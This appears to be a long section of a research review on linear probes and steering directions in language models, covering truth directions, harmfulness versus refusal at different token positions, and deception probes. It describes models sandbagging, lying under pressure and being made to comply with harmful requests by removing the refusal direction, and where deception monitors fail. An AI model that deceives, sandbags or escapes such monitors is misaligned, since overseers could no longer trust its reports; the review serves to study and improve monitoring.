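Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may pick up surface features and that the model has not yet computed truth at those layers. The product *yq* allows another reading. It equals +1 when a statement names the city's own country and −1 when it names another one, so the early direction could encode whether the city and country match, as Paris and France do, while ignoring the "not". Matching them takes knowledge of geography, so it is more than a surface feature, and the model could then compute truth by applying the negation in later layers. On this reading, the early cue is also part of an unfinished computation, and two of the three explanations describe the same process. On either reading, a direction extracted at layer 7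 is not a truth direction, although it classifies plain statements almost perfectly.

The result also suggests a narrower reading of a well-known proposal by Bürger and colleagues that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace spanned by the two components. Their proposal explained why probes for plain statements fail on negated ones. According to Poulis and colleagues, that analysis used only layer 12, where the two components are about equally large. The polarity component dominates a few layers earlier and fades later. The two-dimensional subspace may therefore describe layer 12 accurately, but it seems to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth.

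The same algebra suggests an explanation for an older puzzle. The cosine between the plain direction and the negated one should be

(‖**G**‖² − ‖**P**‖²) / (‖**G**‖² + ‖**P**‖²)

This is about −0.58 with the values from layer 7 and 0 with those from layer 12. The perpendicular pair that Marks and Tegmark found may therefore come from a similar transition point, though only measurements at other layers of their model could show this.

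### Concepts that the model has not yet computed

Arithmetic shows more clearly that a concept can be incomplete at early layers. For equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the probes of Poulis and colleagues reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12, well after the probes for city facts had become nearly perfect. True and false equations with one operation were clearly separate by layer 25, but those with two or three operations were still largely mixed there. The model must compute the result before it can compare it with the proposed answer, so a direction from an earlier layer carries little information about whether the equation is true.

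Two counting tasks vary the amount of computation while keeping the general form of the sentence the same. One uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," and the other lists five cities. The truth of two-city statements became readable as early as that of simple facts, presumably because the model can check the two cities one by one without counting. The truth of five-city statements became readable late, as in arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, while a probe trained on two-city statements scored only 0.57. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the greater length of the five-city statements may also contribute.

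The cosines between probes from different layers show the same division. For simple facts, early-layer probes point in different directions, while late-layer probes, after a sharp transition in the middle of the network, are much more alike. Probes for arithmetic and for longer counting tasks converge only weakly. These results are for bare statements, and adding an instruction to judge correctness also changes the directions. Poulis and colleagues also found that the layer with the best separation differs from task to task, so a study that picks one layer for "truth" will measure some tasks after the model has finished processing them and others before.

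### Two prompts compared at the same layer

A direction can also change late in the network, after the model has computed the concept. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) extracted truth directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under a prompt to answer honestly and under 156 versions of a prompt to lie. They measured the cosine between the honest and lying directions at each layer. The two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the later layers.

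A turning frame cannot explain this if it turns the same way under both prompts, because the turn would cancel out of every comparison. Oskin found that one rotation per step fits separate sets of inputs, which supports that assumption, but only in much smaller models. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would push the cosine towards 0, not −1.

To find out where the reversal comes from, Yang and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They copied the average activity of selected heads from lying runs into honest ones. Doing this for a handful of heads in the middle layers moved the model's answers most of the way towards those of the lying runs and increased the rotation of the truth direction. Doing it for the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers infer that the rotation and the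 lying share a cause, but do not claim that one produces the other.

Yang and colleagues describe the model as first retrieving the fact and then transforming its representation of truth to follow the instruction. A simpler possibility is that the late layers mainly represent the answer the model is about to give. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction, so it answered "true" to true statements under the honest prompt and "false" to them under the lying prompt. If the late layers mainly represent the answer, the difference between their activations for true and false statements will reverse under the lying prompt even if the model's representation of the facts stays the same. Truth and answer are exact opposites in all the lying trials they kept, so we can't tell from the reversed cosine which of the two the late direction follows.

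## Comparisons across token positions

Most of the directions described so far come from activations at the last token of a prompt. These activations can draw on the whole prompt, but in a chat prompt the model also uses them to produce the first word of its reply. If they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the difference might reflect either what the model has computed about the request or whether the reply will start with "Sorry" or "Sure". Researchers can test this by also reading activations at an earlier token.

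### Why positions differ

An activation can draw only on earlier text. The model learns during training to predict the next token at every position, so each activation also has to contain the information needed for that prediction.

The table applies this to a question that Llama 3 needlessly refuses, in Llama 3's chat format.

| Part of the prompt | Place from the end | What the model predicts next |
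|---|---|---|
| Formatting that opens the user's turn | | |
| "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company" | | |
| **"?" (last instruction token)** | 6 | A formatting marker |
| Marker that ends the user's turn | 5 | A formatting marker |
| Marker that opens a header | 4 | "assistant" |
| The word "assistant" | 3 | A formatting marker |
| Marker that closes the header | 2 | A line break |
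| **Line break (last formatting token)** | 1 | The first word of the reply |

Both tokens in bold come after the complete request, and the formatting between them is the same in every prompt. The correct prediction at the last instruction token is a marker that doesn't depend on the request, while at the last formatting token it depends heavily on whether the model will comply. We should therefore expect activations at the last formatting token to hold more information about the reply, though activations can also hold information about words further ahead. In a longer conversation, the same formatting recurs at every turn, with more text before it each time.

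### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two positions in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The researchers first deleted the formatting after the request and had the models respond without it. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The activation at the last instruction token is the same with or without the later formatting, so the lost refusals must depend on computation at the formatting tokens. However, all three models still refused most harmful requests without the formatting, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

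The main experiment relies on cases where harmfulness and refusal come apart. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, μ refused harmful) − cos(h, μ accepted harmless)

A positive score places a request with the refused harmful ones. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as the question about leaving a job. On average, they fell as follows:

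| Request | At the last instruction token | At the last formatting token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | With refused harmful requests | With accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | With accepted harmless requests | With refused harmful requests |

Requests group by whether they are harmful at the last instruction token, and by whether the model refuses them at the last formatting token. The grouping by harmfulness held across layers in all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tried two tokens before the last instruction token and every formatting token after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched request grouped by harmfulness in every model.

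Similarity between requests from the same dataset could explain part of the contrast between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues looked for accepted harmful requests separately for each position, and for the last instruction token they could draw more of them from the datasets that also supplied the refused harmful requests.

A second analysis avoids this problem by scoring each request at both positions. The researchers computed a harmfulness score at the last instruction token, using the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal score at the last formatting token, using the averages for refused and accepted requests. Each score is the mean of *s* over all layers. In Llama 2, the two scores rose together for requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had negative harmfulness scores, and many of the harmful requests that it accepted had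 positive ones.

The averages hide large differences between models. Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a classifier, with zero as the cut-off, and measured its accuracy on the mismatched requests:

| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The score is good at recognising needless refusals, but it classed as harmless over 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted. The accuracy figures fit two explanations. The models may have accepted these requests because they did not represent them as harmful, in which case the score would correctly reflect the models' representations despite misclassifying the requests. Or the last instruction token may track harmfulness less cleanly than the averages suggest.

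### One contrast, two directions

The harmfulness direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last formatting token. The model refused most of the harmful requests in the sample and accepted the harmless ones, so the two directions compare largely the same groups of requests and differ mainly in token position.

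Even so, their average cosine in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. For comparison, new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted ones had an average of −0.14. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the low cosine between positions. Under the formula of Said and colleagues, two noisy estimates of one shared direction would have an expected cosine of 0.1 only if split-half agreement were about 0.05 at both positions. These directions steer the model, which estimates that poor would hardly do.

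Steering with either direction makes models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 produced refusals in 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 produced them in 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. These results can't show whether the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request or only pushes the model towards refusing, because both would produce the same words.

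### The reply-inversion task

To separate the two possibilities, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer for a harmful request is an agreeable word. They rewrote each request as something a user wants to do and added, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The correct answer is "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No", a word typical of refusals, for a harmless one. A direction that makes a harmless request seem more harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a direction that promotes refusal should leave it as "No".

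| Request | Unsteered answer | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it mostly leaves "Certainly" |

Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if the direction governs agreeing and declining. The main results are for Qwen2, but the researchers found similar results in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. They had to adapt the wording to each model because the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

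This is much better evidence than the refusal rates, because here the two directions push the model towards opposite words. But the interventions differed in position as well as direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, and the refusal direction to every input token, including the formatting. In Qwen2, adding the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens had almost no effect. This is consistent with the claim that refusal takes shape late in the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show what the harmfulness direction would do at the formatting tokens.

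Zhao and colleagues also separated harmfulness from refusal by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

The last formatting token also carries information beyond what the model is about to do. After the fine-tuning, the researchers took the difference in activations at that token between harmful requests that the model now accepted and harmless ones that it had always accepted. The model refused neither group, yet adding this difference to new harmless requests still produced high refusal rates. A tendency to refuse may remain at that position but no longer decide the reply, or the assessment of harm may have been copied forward from the request. The researchers cite work by Siu and colleagues that favours the first explanation. In that work, the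 difference at the same position between harmful and harmless requests that were both refused was not an effective way to produce refusals. It should have been effective if a copied assessment of harm were enough to trigger refusal.

### Directions from the reply

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the comparison to the reply. They kept the two prompt directions, computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and added two more from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of a reply. Let *B* be the average for replies to benign requests, *H* for harmful replies and *R* for refusals. The new directions are

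harmfulness in the reply = H − B

refusal in the reply = R − H

The researchers obtained harmful replies by removing the refusal direction from the model while it answered, so *R* and *H* come from the same requests. The reply's refusal direction should therefore not reflect the topic. The reply's harmfulness direction may reflect it, because *H* and *B* come from different requests.

The directions separate more in some layers and models than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompt directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. All four directions overlapped strongly at layer 12. By layer 27, each prompt direction was still aligned with the reply direction for the same concept, but directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

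Qwen-2.5-7B looks quite different. Its two prompt directions had cosines of only 0.05–0.17 across most of the network, without the strong overlap in the middle layers. The reply directions behaved as follows:

| Pair of directions in Qwen-2.5-7B | Cosine at layer 12 | Cosine at layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, prompt and reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal, prompt and reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

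In this model, the directions for two different concepts read from the reply are more alike than the directions for one concept read from the prompt and from the reply, so a direction depends more on token position than on the concept.

The two reply directions, H − B and R − H, contain *H* with opposite signs, so their cosine would be −0.5 if the three averages were unrelated and of equal length. The measured cosines are positive in both models (0.45 and 0.27 in Llama at the same two layers). A positive cosine means that (H − B) · (R − H) > 0, so refusals score higher along the reply's "harmfulness" direction than harmful replies do. This would be strange for a measure of how harmful the text is, but it would make sense if the direction partly tracks the harmfulness of the request, which a refusal may mention openly.

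Chua and colleagues report that the four-direction structure recurs in five model families. They chose the layers for this comparison using a score that is higher when the concepts are well separated and prompt and reply are aligned, so the recurrence is partly due to how they chose the layers. Even at those layers, they describe the prompt directions in Mistral and Qwen as more entangled than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the low prompt cosines they report for Qwen.

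The Llama result may help explain the earlier steering experiment. In Llama 3, steering with the harmfulness direction produced the most refusals at layer 9, close to the depth where the two prompt directions overlap most in Llama 3.1. Some of those refusals could come from a refusal component within the harmfulness direction. However, the two studies used different versions of the model, and the reply-inversion results for Llama 3 show that the overlap can't be complete.

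Chua and colleagues found that when a model failed to refuse a harmful request, the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both were weak at the end of the prompt. In many of these cases, a harmfulness signal then appeared during the reply. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. But the reply tokens include the harmful text itself, so the signal may only represent a property of what the model has already written, without affecting what it writes next.

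### Choosing a token for 512 concepts

The choice of token also matters for concepts other than harmfulness. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested how it affects steering for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The concepts were fears, places someone might love, personas, kinds of expert and moods. For each concept, they used 400 prompts asking for thoughts on a general statement. Half of the prompts began with an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. They extracted directions from each of the last four formatting tokens, steered the model with them, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's answers to five questions expressed the concept.

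| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header-opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header-closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

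The success rate for fears falls from 74.5% at the header-opening marker to 9.3% at the next token, "assistant". A researcher who had tried only the later tokens might have concluded that the model has no usable direction for fears. The figures above come from a nonlinear extraction method, but the difference of means gave nearly the same pattern, with 72.5% at the header-opening marker and about 6% at each of the other three tokens.

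The last row comes from a rule for choosing the token automatically. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues add up the weights that each candidate token places on the concept instruction, find each candidate's highest total across all prompts, and choose the candidate with the largest one. Different layers can therefore use different tokens. This rule worked better than choosing the token whose activation changed most when the instruction was added.

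Much of the gain comes from matching the token to the type of concept, since using the best fixed token for each type would give an average of 73.5%. But the rule finds these tokens without a steering test for every option, and for experts it does far better than any fixed token. The researchers report about 95% success for their full method, but that figure isn't due to token choice alone, because the method also replaces the yes/no training labels with attention weights.

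It is unclear why the best token varies. Mood directions work well at tokens close to the reply, perhaps because a mood changes the opening words of almost any answer, whereas a fear of marriage is relevant to few of the statements. But preparation for the next word can't fully explain the variation, because the header-opening marker and "assistant" both come before fixed formatting, yet they have the highest and lowest averages of the four tokens.

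### Counting from the end of the prompt

Researchers often specify a position by counting back from the end. Under different chat formats, the same count picks out tokens with different functions.

| Place from the end | Llama 3 | Qwen2, ending in "assistant" | Qwen2, with a final line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line break | "assistant" | Line break |
| 2 | Header-closing marker | Marker that opens the model's turn | "assistant" |
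| 3 | "assistant" | Line break between the two turns | Marker that opens the model's turn |

Llama 2's chat format closes the instruction with "[/INST]", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens, including the third from the end of the prompt. In a bare prompt without chat formatting, the third token from the end is part of the content. Two studies that both read activations at "position −3" may therefore measure different things, one an assessment made while the model processes the request and the other a step in preparing the reply.

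Naming the token by its function is safer but doesn't guarantee a match. Llama 2's format has no "assistant" token, and neighbouring formatting tokens in a single model can behave very differently, as the steering results for fears show. Averaging over many tokens avoids the counting problem but mixes positions that may carry different information.

Always using the last token keeps a study consistent but doesn't show that its results hold at other positions. Henry used the last token by default in a study of where concepts form in 35 models, and acknowledges that the layers the study identified may not apply to concepts encoded at other positions.

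### What a "harmlessness direction" may be

A researcher might subtract the average activation of harmful requests from that of harmless ones and call the result a harmlessness direction. If the activations come from the last formatting token, the direction probably largely reflects preparation to comply. A request can then score high because the model is about to answer, even if the model represents the request as harmful. If the activations come from the last instruction token, the direction is closer to an assessment of the request. The reply-inversion task supports this reading, although the direction also differs between types of harm and gives mixed results on requests the model wrongly accepts.

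Ordinary examples can't show whether a direction measures how harmful the model judges a request to be or whether it refuses, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. To tell these apart, researchers need requests where the model's assessment doesn't match its reply, or a task that reverses the usual reply.

A model's preparation for its reply can also lower the cosine between self-report and behaviour directions. This can happen, for example, when a questionnaire reply must begin with a number and a task reply must begin with the name of an option.

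## Transfer tests across prompts and instructions

A monitor for deception or harmfulness usually relies on a frozen probe, which researchers train once and then apply to new prompts. Transfer tests measure how well the probe works on those prompts. Ideally, the examples, layer and token position stay the same so that only the prompt changes.

A low AUROC in such a test can have more than one cause. If a probe refitted under the new prompt does no better, the activations under that prompt contain little linear information about the concept, and no direction could have transferred. If the refitted probe does well, the concept is still linearly readable, but along a different direction. Training one probe on data from both prompts can then show whether a single direction works for both.

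### The same statements with and without an instruction

Poulis and colleagues kept the statements fixed and changed the text around them. The bare prompt contains only the statement, while the instructed prompt adds "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained probes under both prompts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared the probes' directions, and applied the bare-prompt probes to activations from the instructed prompt.

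| Statements | Cosine between the two probes | Bare-prompt probe on the instructed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| City facts: plain, negated, or two joined by "and" | Low, becoming nearly perpendicular | Sharp drops at certain layers for plain and negated facts |
| Counting cities | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | Consistently much worse |
| Arithmetic | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | Worse, but no collapse |

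Cosine similarity between the probes predicted transfer poorly. Probes for counting became more similar in the last layers but transferred badly at every layer, while probes for city facts were nearly perpendicular but failed to transfer only at certain layers.

Other instructions, such as asking whether the statement is "TRUE or FALSE", gave directions very similar to that of the first instruction, so the exact wording mattered little. The large difference was between the bare statement and any instructed prompt. Control prompts suggest where it comes from:

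| Text before the statement | Text after it | Direction compared with the bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | None | Very similar |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" or "Answer." | Very different |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Different in most layers, but less so |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Different in most layers, but less so |

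The question alone barely changes the direction, but the direction changes a lot when "Answer:" is added, even after a meaningless sentence. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from reading the activation where the model is about to reply, as with the last formatting token of a chat prompt.

The request to judge correctness also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation equations classified city facts with a mean AUROC of 0.96 under the bare prompt and 1.0 under the instructions. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly under the bare prompt but reached 0.96 under the instructions. The control prompts produced no such gain.

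The instruction may make the model turn different kinds of truth into the same kind of answer, which the probes then detect. However, one instruction asked only whether the model was able to evaluate the statement. The correct reply could be "yes" whether the statement was true or false, yet the direction still matched the others. In the Gemma models, the benefit appeared mainly for probes trained on counting, and in some tasks the instructions made truth less clearly readable or readable only at later layers.

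### Adding background information

A prompt can also supply facts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using eight datasets that included fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. They told the model to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each condition, they took the difference between two activations at the last prompt token:

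v = a(true answer) − a(false answer)

They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage. In all four models, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became much more similar in the middle ones. The angle was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, but it never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle for contradictory passages increased again in later layers.

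This is good evidence that context changes how the model prepares its answer, but weaker evidence about truth. Both activations in each vector belong to the same statement, so relabelling a true statement as false reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The angles therefore don't depend on whether the labels are correct. They measure how the passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it.

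### Why nearly perpendicular probes can agree

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a reason why cosines predict transfer so poorly. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which activations hardly vary. They propose weighting it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = (uᵀΣv) / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

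Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second. The probes give similar scores because the second axis contributes almost nothing to them. Their weighted cosine is 0.98, although their ordinary cosine is −0.98.

Activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct have 8,192 entries, but the effective number of dimensions in the data was below 100. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

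The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, which makes the 98% less surprising. In this study, a probe trained on the test dataset classified it almost perfectly, so its scores closely followed the labels. Any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will also classify well. The weighted cosine is therefore better understood as another form of transfer test than as an independent explanation of transfer. It still shows that the nearly perpendicular probes of Poulis and colleagues could give similar scores.

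### Truth directions of varying generality

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They added two datasets about lying:

- In the sycophancy set, the model first answers a science question on its own. It then sees the question again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and gives an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, that counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, it keeps its original answer.
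- In the expectation-inverted set, statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". True statements count as lies here, because the user expects false ones.

Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another's datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist, and that a failed transfer may only show that the probe missed a general direction.

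The general direction can't measure factual truth, though, because to succeed on every dataset it must rank true statements above false ones normally and below them after the instruction to be dishonest. It might instead track whether a statement is what the prompt calls for. A probe that tracked factual truth under both prompts would score close to 0 on the inverted labels, not 0.55, so the instruction appears to have disrupted the original direction. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that honest and lying prompts give perpendicular truth directions in middle layers.

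A joint probe can also succeed without any shared representation. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) under one prompt and along (0, 1) under another. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false statements under both. Joint training can therefore show that one detector works in several settings without showing that the model uses a single direction.

The evidence for domain-specific directions is more direct. When Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, probes trained on a single domain still classified that domain accurately, but their accuracy on the others fell towards chance. Steering with the specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering with the general one slightly degraded performance.

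Chat training also affects transfer. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though a change in probe performance doesn't establish the cause.

### Deception probes and the instructions behind them

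Some probes have transferred very well. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts paired with instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested it on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. The training examples look nothing like these scenarios, yet Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96.

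Natarajan and colleagues examine how much this success depends on the instructions. In their training data, the model's reply is the same under the honest and the deceptive instruction, so the probe can't use its content to predict the label. They also leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. This should push the probe towards features of the intention to deceive.

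In one study, researchers wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some targeted specific kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment or forgery. Others expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words, and seven were controls for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. The researchers trained 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, layer, factual statements and tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated this analysis in Llama 3.3 70B.

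| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how much each choice varied. The Gemma probes came from only three layers, and the training statements were all simple facts, whereas the instructions covered very different kinds of deception. The results therefore don't show that rewording one instruction has such a large effect. The small share for layers also doesn't rule out large changes in direction between layers, because training and testing a probe at the same layer hides them.

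The effect of the instruction pair varied widely between the ten test datasets. For five of them, the table compares the default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with the best pair aimed at a specific kind of deception. Three of the five come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

| Test dataset | AUROC, default pair | AUROC, best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
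| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game, with explicit prompts to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |

Specific instructions help, but the kinds of deception overlap. Across all ten datasets, the default pair averaged 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the pairs using the test results. The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

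Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations on those nine therefore allowed almost perfect classification, and the default probe failed because its direction didn't fit. Some of the directly trained probes' performance may come from cues specific to each dataset, since they were trained and tested on the same kind of scenario.

In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag honest replies when the role calls for lying. Such behavior would help explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5, and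 resembles the reversed ranking on the expectation-inverted set.

The sandbagging scores are harder to reconcile, since the same instruction pair gave 0.518 in Gemma but more than 0.96 in the original work. Gemma generated its own test responses, so the model or its answers may explain the gap as much as the probe does. Success on one set of strategic-deception tests doesn't show that a single direction detects deception in general.

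### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Outside experiments, a model may deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to omit something. The spontaneous scenarios only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it did.

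At layer 35, with activations from the response, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Random directions would give about 0.011, so the two settings clearly share something. Transfer was strong in one direction and weaker in the other:

| Training → test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.999 |
| Instructed → spontaneous, best case | 0.918 |
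| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.981 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also works on the more obvious instructed cases. Another possible explanation is that the labels in the instructed data come from the prompt, so a probe can succeed there by detecting the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous data. An AUROC of 0.918 is still good evidence that probes trained on instructed deception can detect some uninstructed deception, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found.

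Classifiers that also had to name the type of deception transferred much worse. Those trained on instructed data recognised 99.5% of spontaneous honest replies, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. They seem to have labelled most replies honest. This could happen if spontaneous deception scores lower along the same direction, making a cut-off set on instructed data too high.

### Subtypes of harm

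The concept of harm covers very different requests. Maruyama and Pace extracted directions for seven subtypes in Olmo 3 7B by comparing about 1,000 harmful prompts per subtype with the same set of harmless ones. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related requests were relatively similar. Those for hate speech and discrimination were less similar to these, and the direction for privacy violations differed most.

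The directions are all computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which should make them look more alike than they are, so the differences between them are more convincing. But those differences may partly reflect vocabulary, because the broad pattern was already visible at the first training checkpoint. At that checkpoint, the directions classified ordinary test prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9, which fell to roughly 0.6–0.8 when the researchers reworded the prompts. LessWrong's automated screening rejected this exploratory post, so it deserves less weight than the papers.

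### Evidence that directions stay aligned

The clearest support for stability across templates comes from robot-control models. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for concepts such as "knife" and "gasoline" from sentences in different templates, for example "move the knife to" and "pick up the knife and". Directions for the same concept under different templates were much more similar than directions for different concepts under the same template.

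Wen and colleagues then used directions from two sets of templates to suppress unsafe actions. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with one set and 8.7% with the other, and the robot completed 75.6% and 74.9% of its tasks, respectively. The similar results suggest that the choice of template mattered little. The completion rates are puzzling, though, because the rate in the main experiments was 59.2%, and Wen and colleagues say they used the same benchmark and setup for both.

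The test is also fairly easy. Every sentence names the object, so the direction may track the word "knife" through small changes in phrasing. The test doesn't show whether a direction for an abstract concept such as honesty still works when the model's task changes.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that concept directions are stable across contexts. Transformers pass information through linear operations, including the final step that produces next-token scores. If such an operation can read a feature from the activation *h* in every context by computing *w* · *h*, where *w* is a fixed vector, then changes to *h* perpendicular to *w* don't affect the result. The operation therefore uses only the information along the direction of *w*.

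This follows from the definitions, but it assumes that one fixed readout works in every context, which is much of what transfer tests are meant to find out. It also doesn't guarantee that researchers will extract that direction, because a difference of means also picks up any other feature that differs between the classes. If **d** is the fixed direction, the result under prompt *i* is

a**d** + **e**ᵢ

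where **e**ᵢ is the contribution of the other feature. If **e**₁ and **e**₂ are perpendicular to **d** and to each other, and each is twice as long as a**d**, the two extracted directions have a cosine of only 0.2. But **d** itself hasn't changed and can still be read under both prompts.

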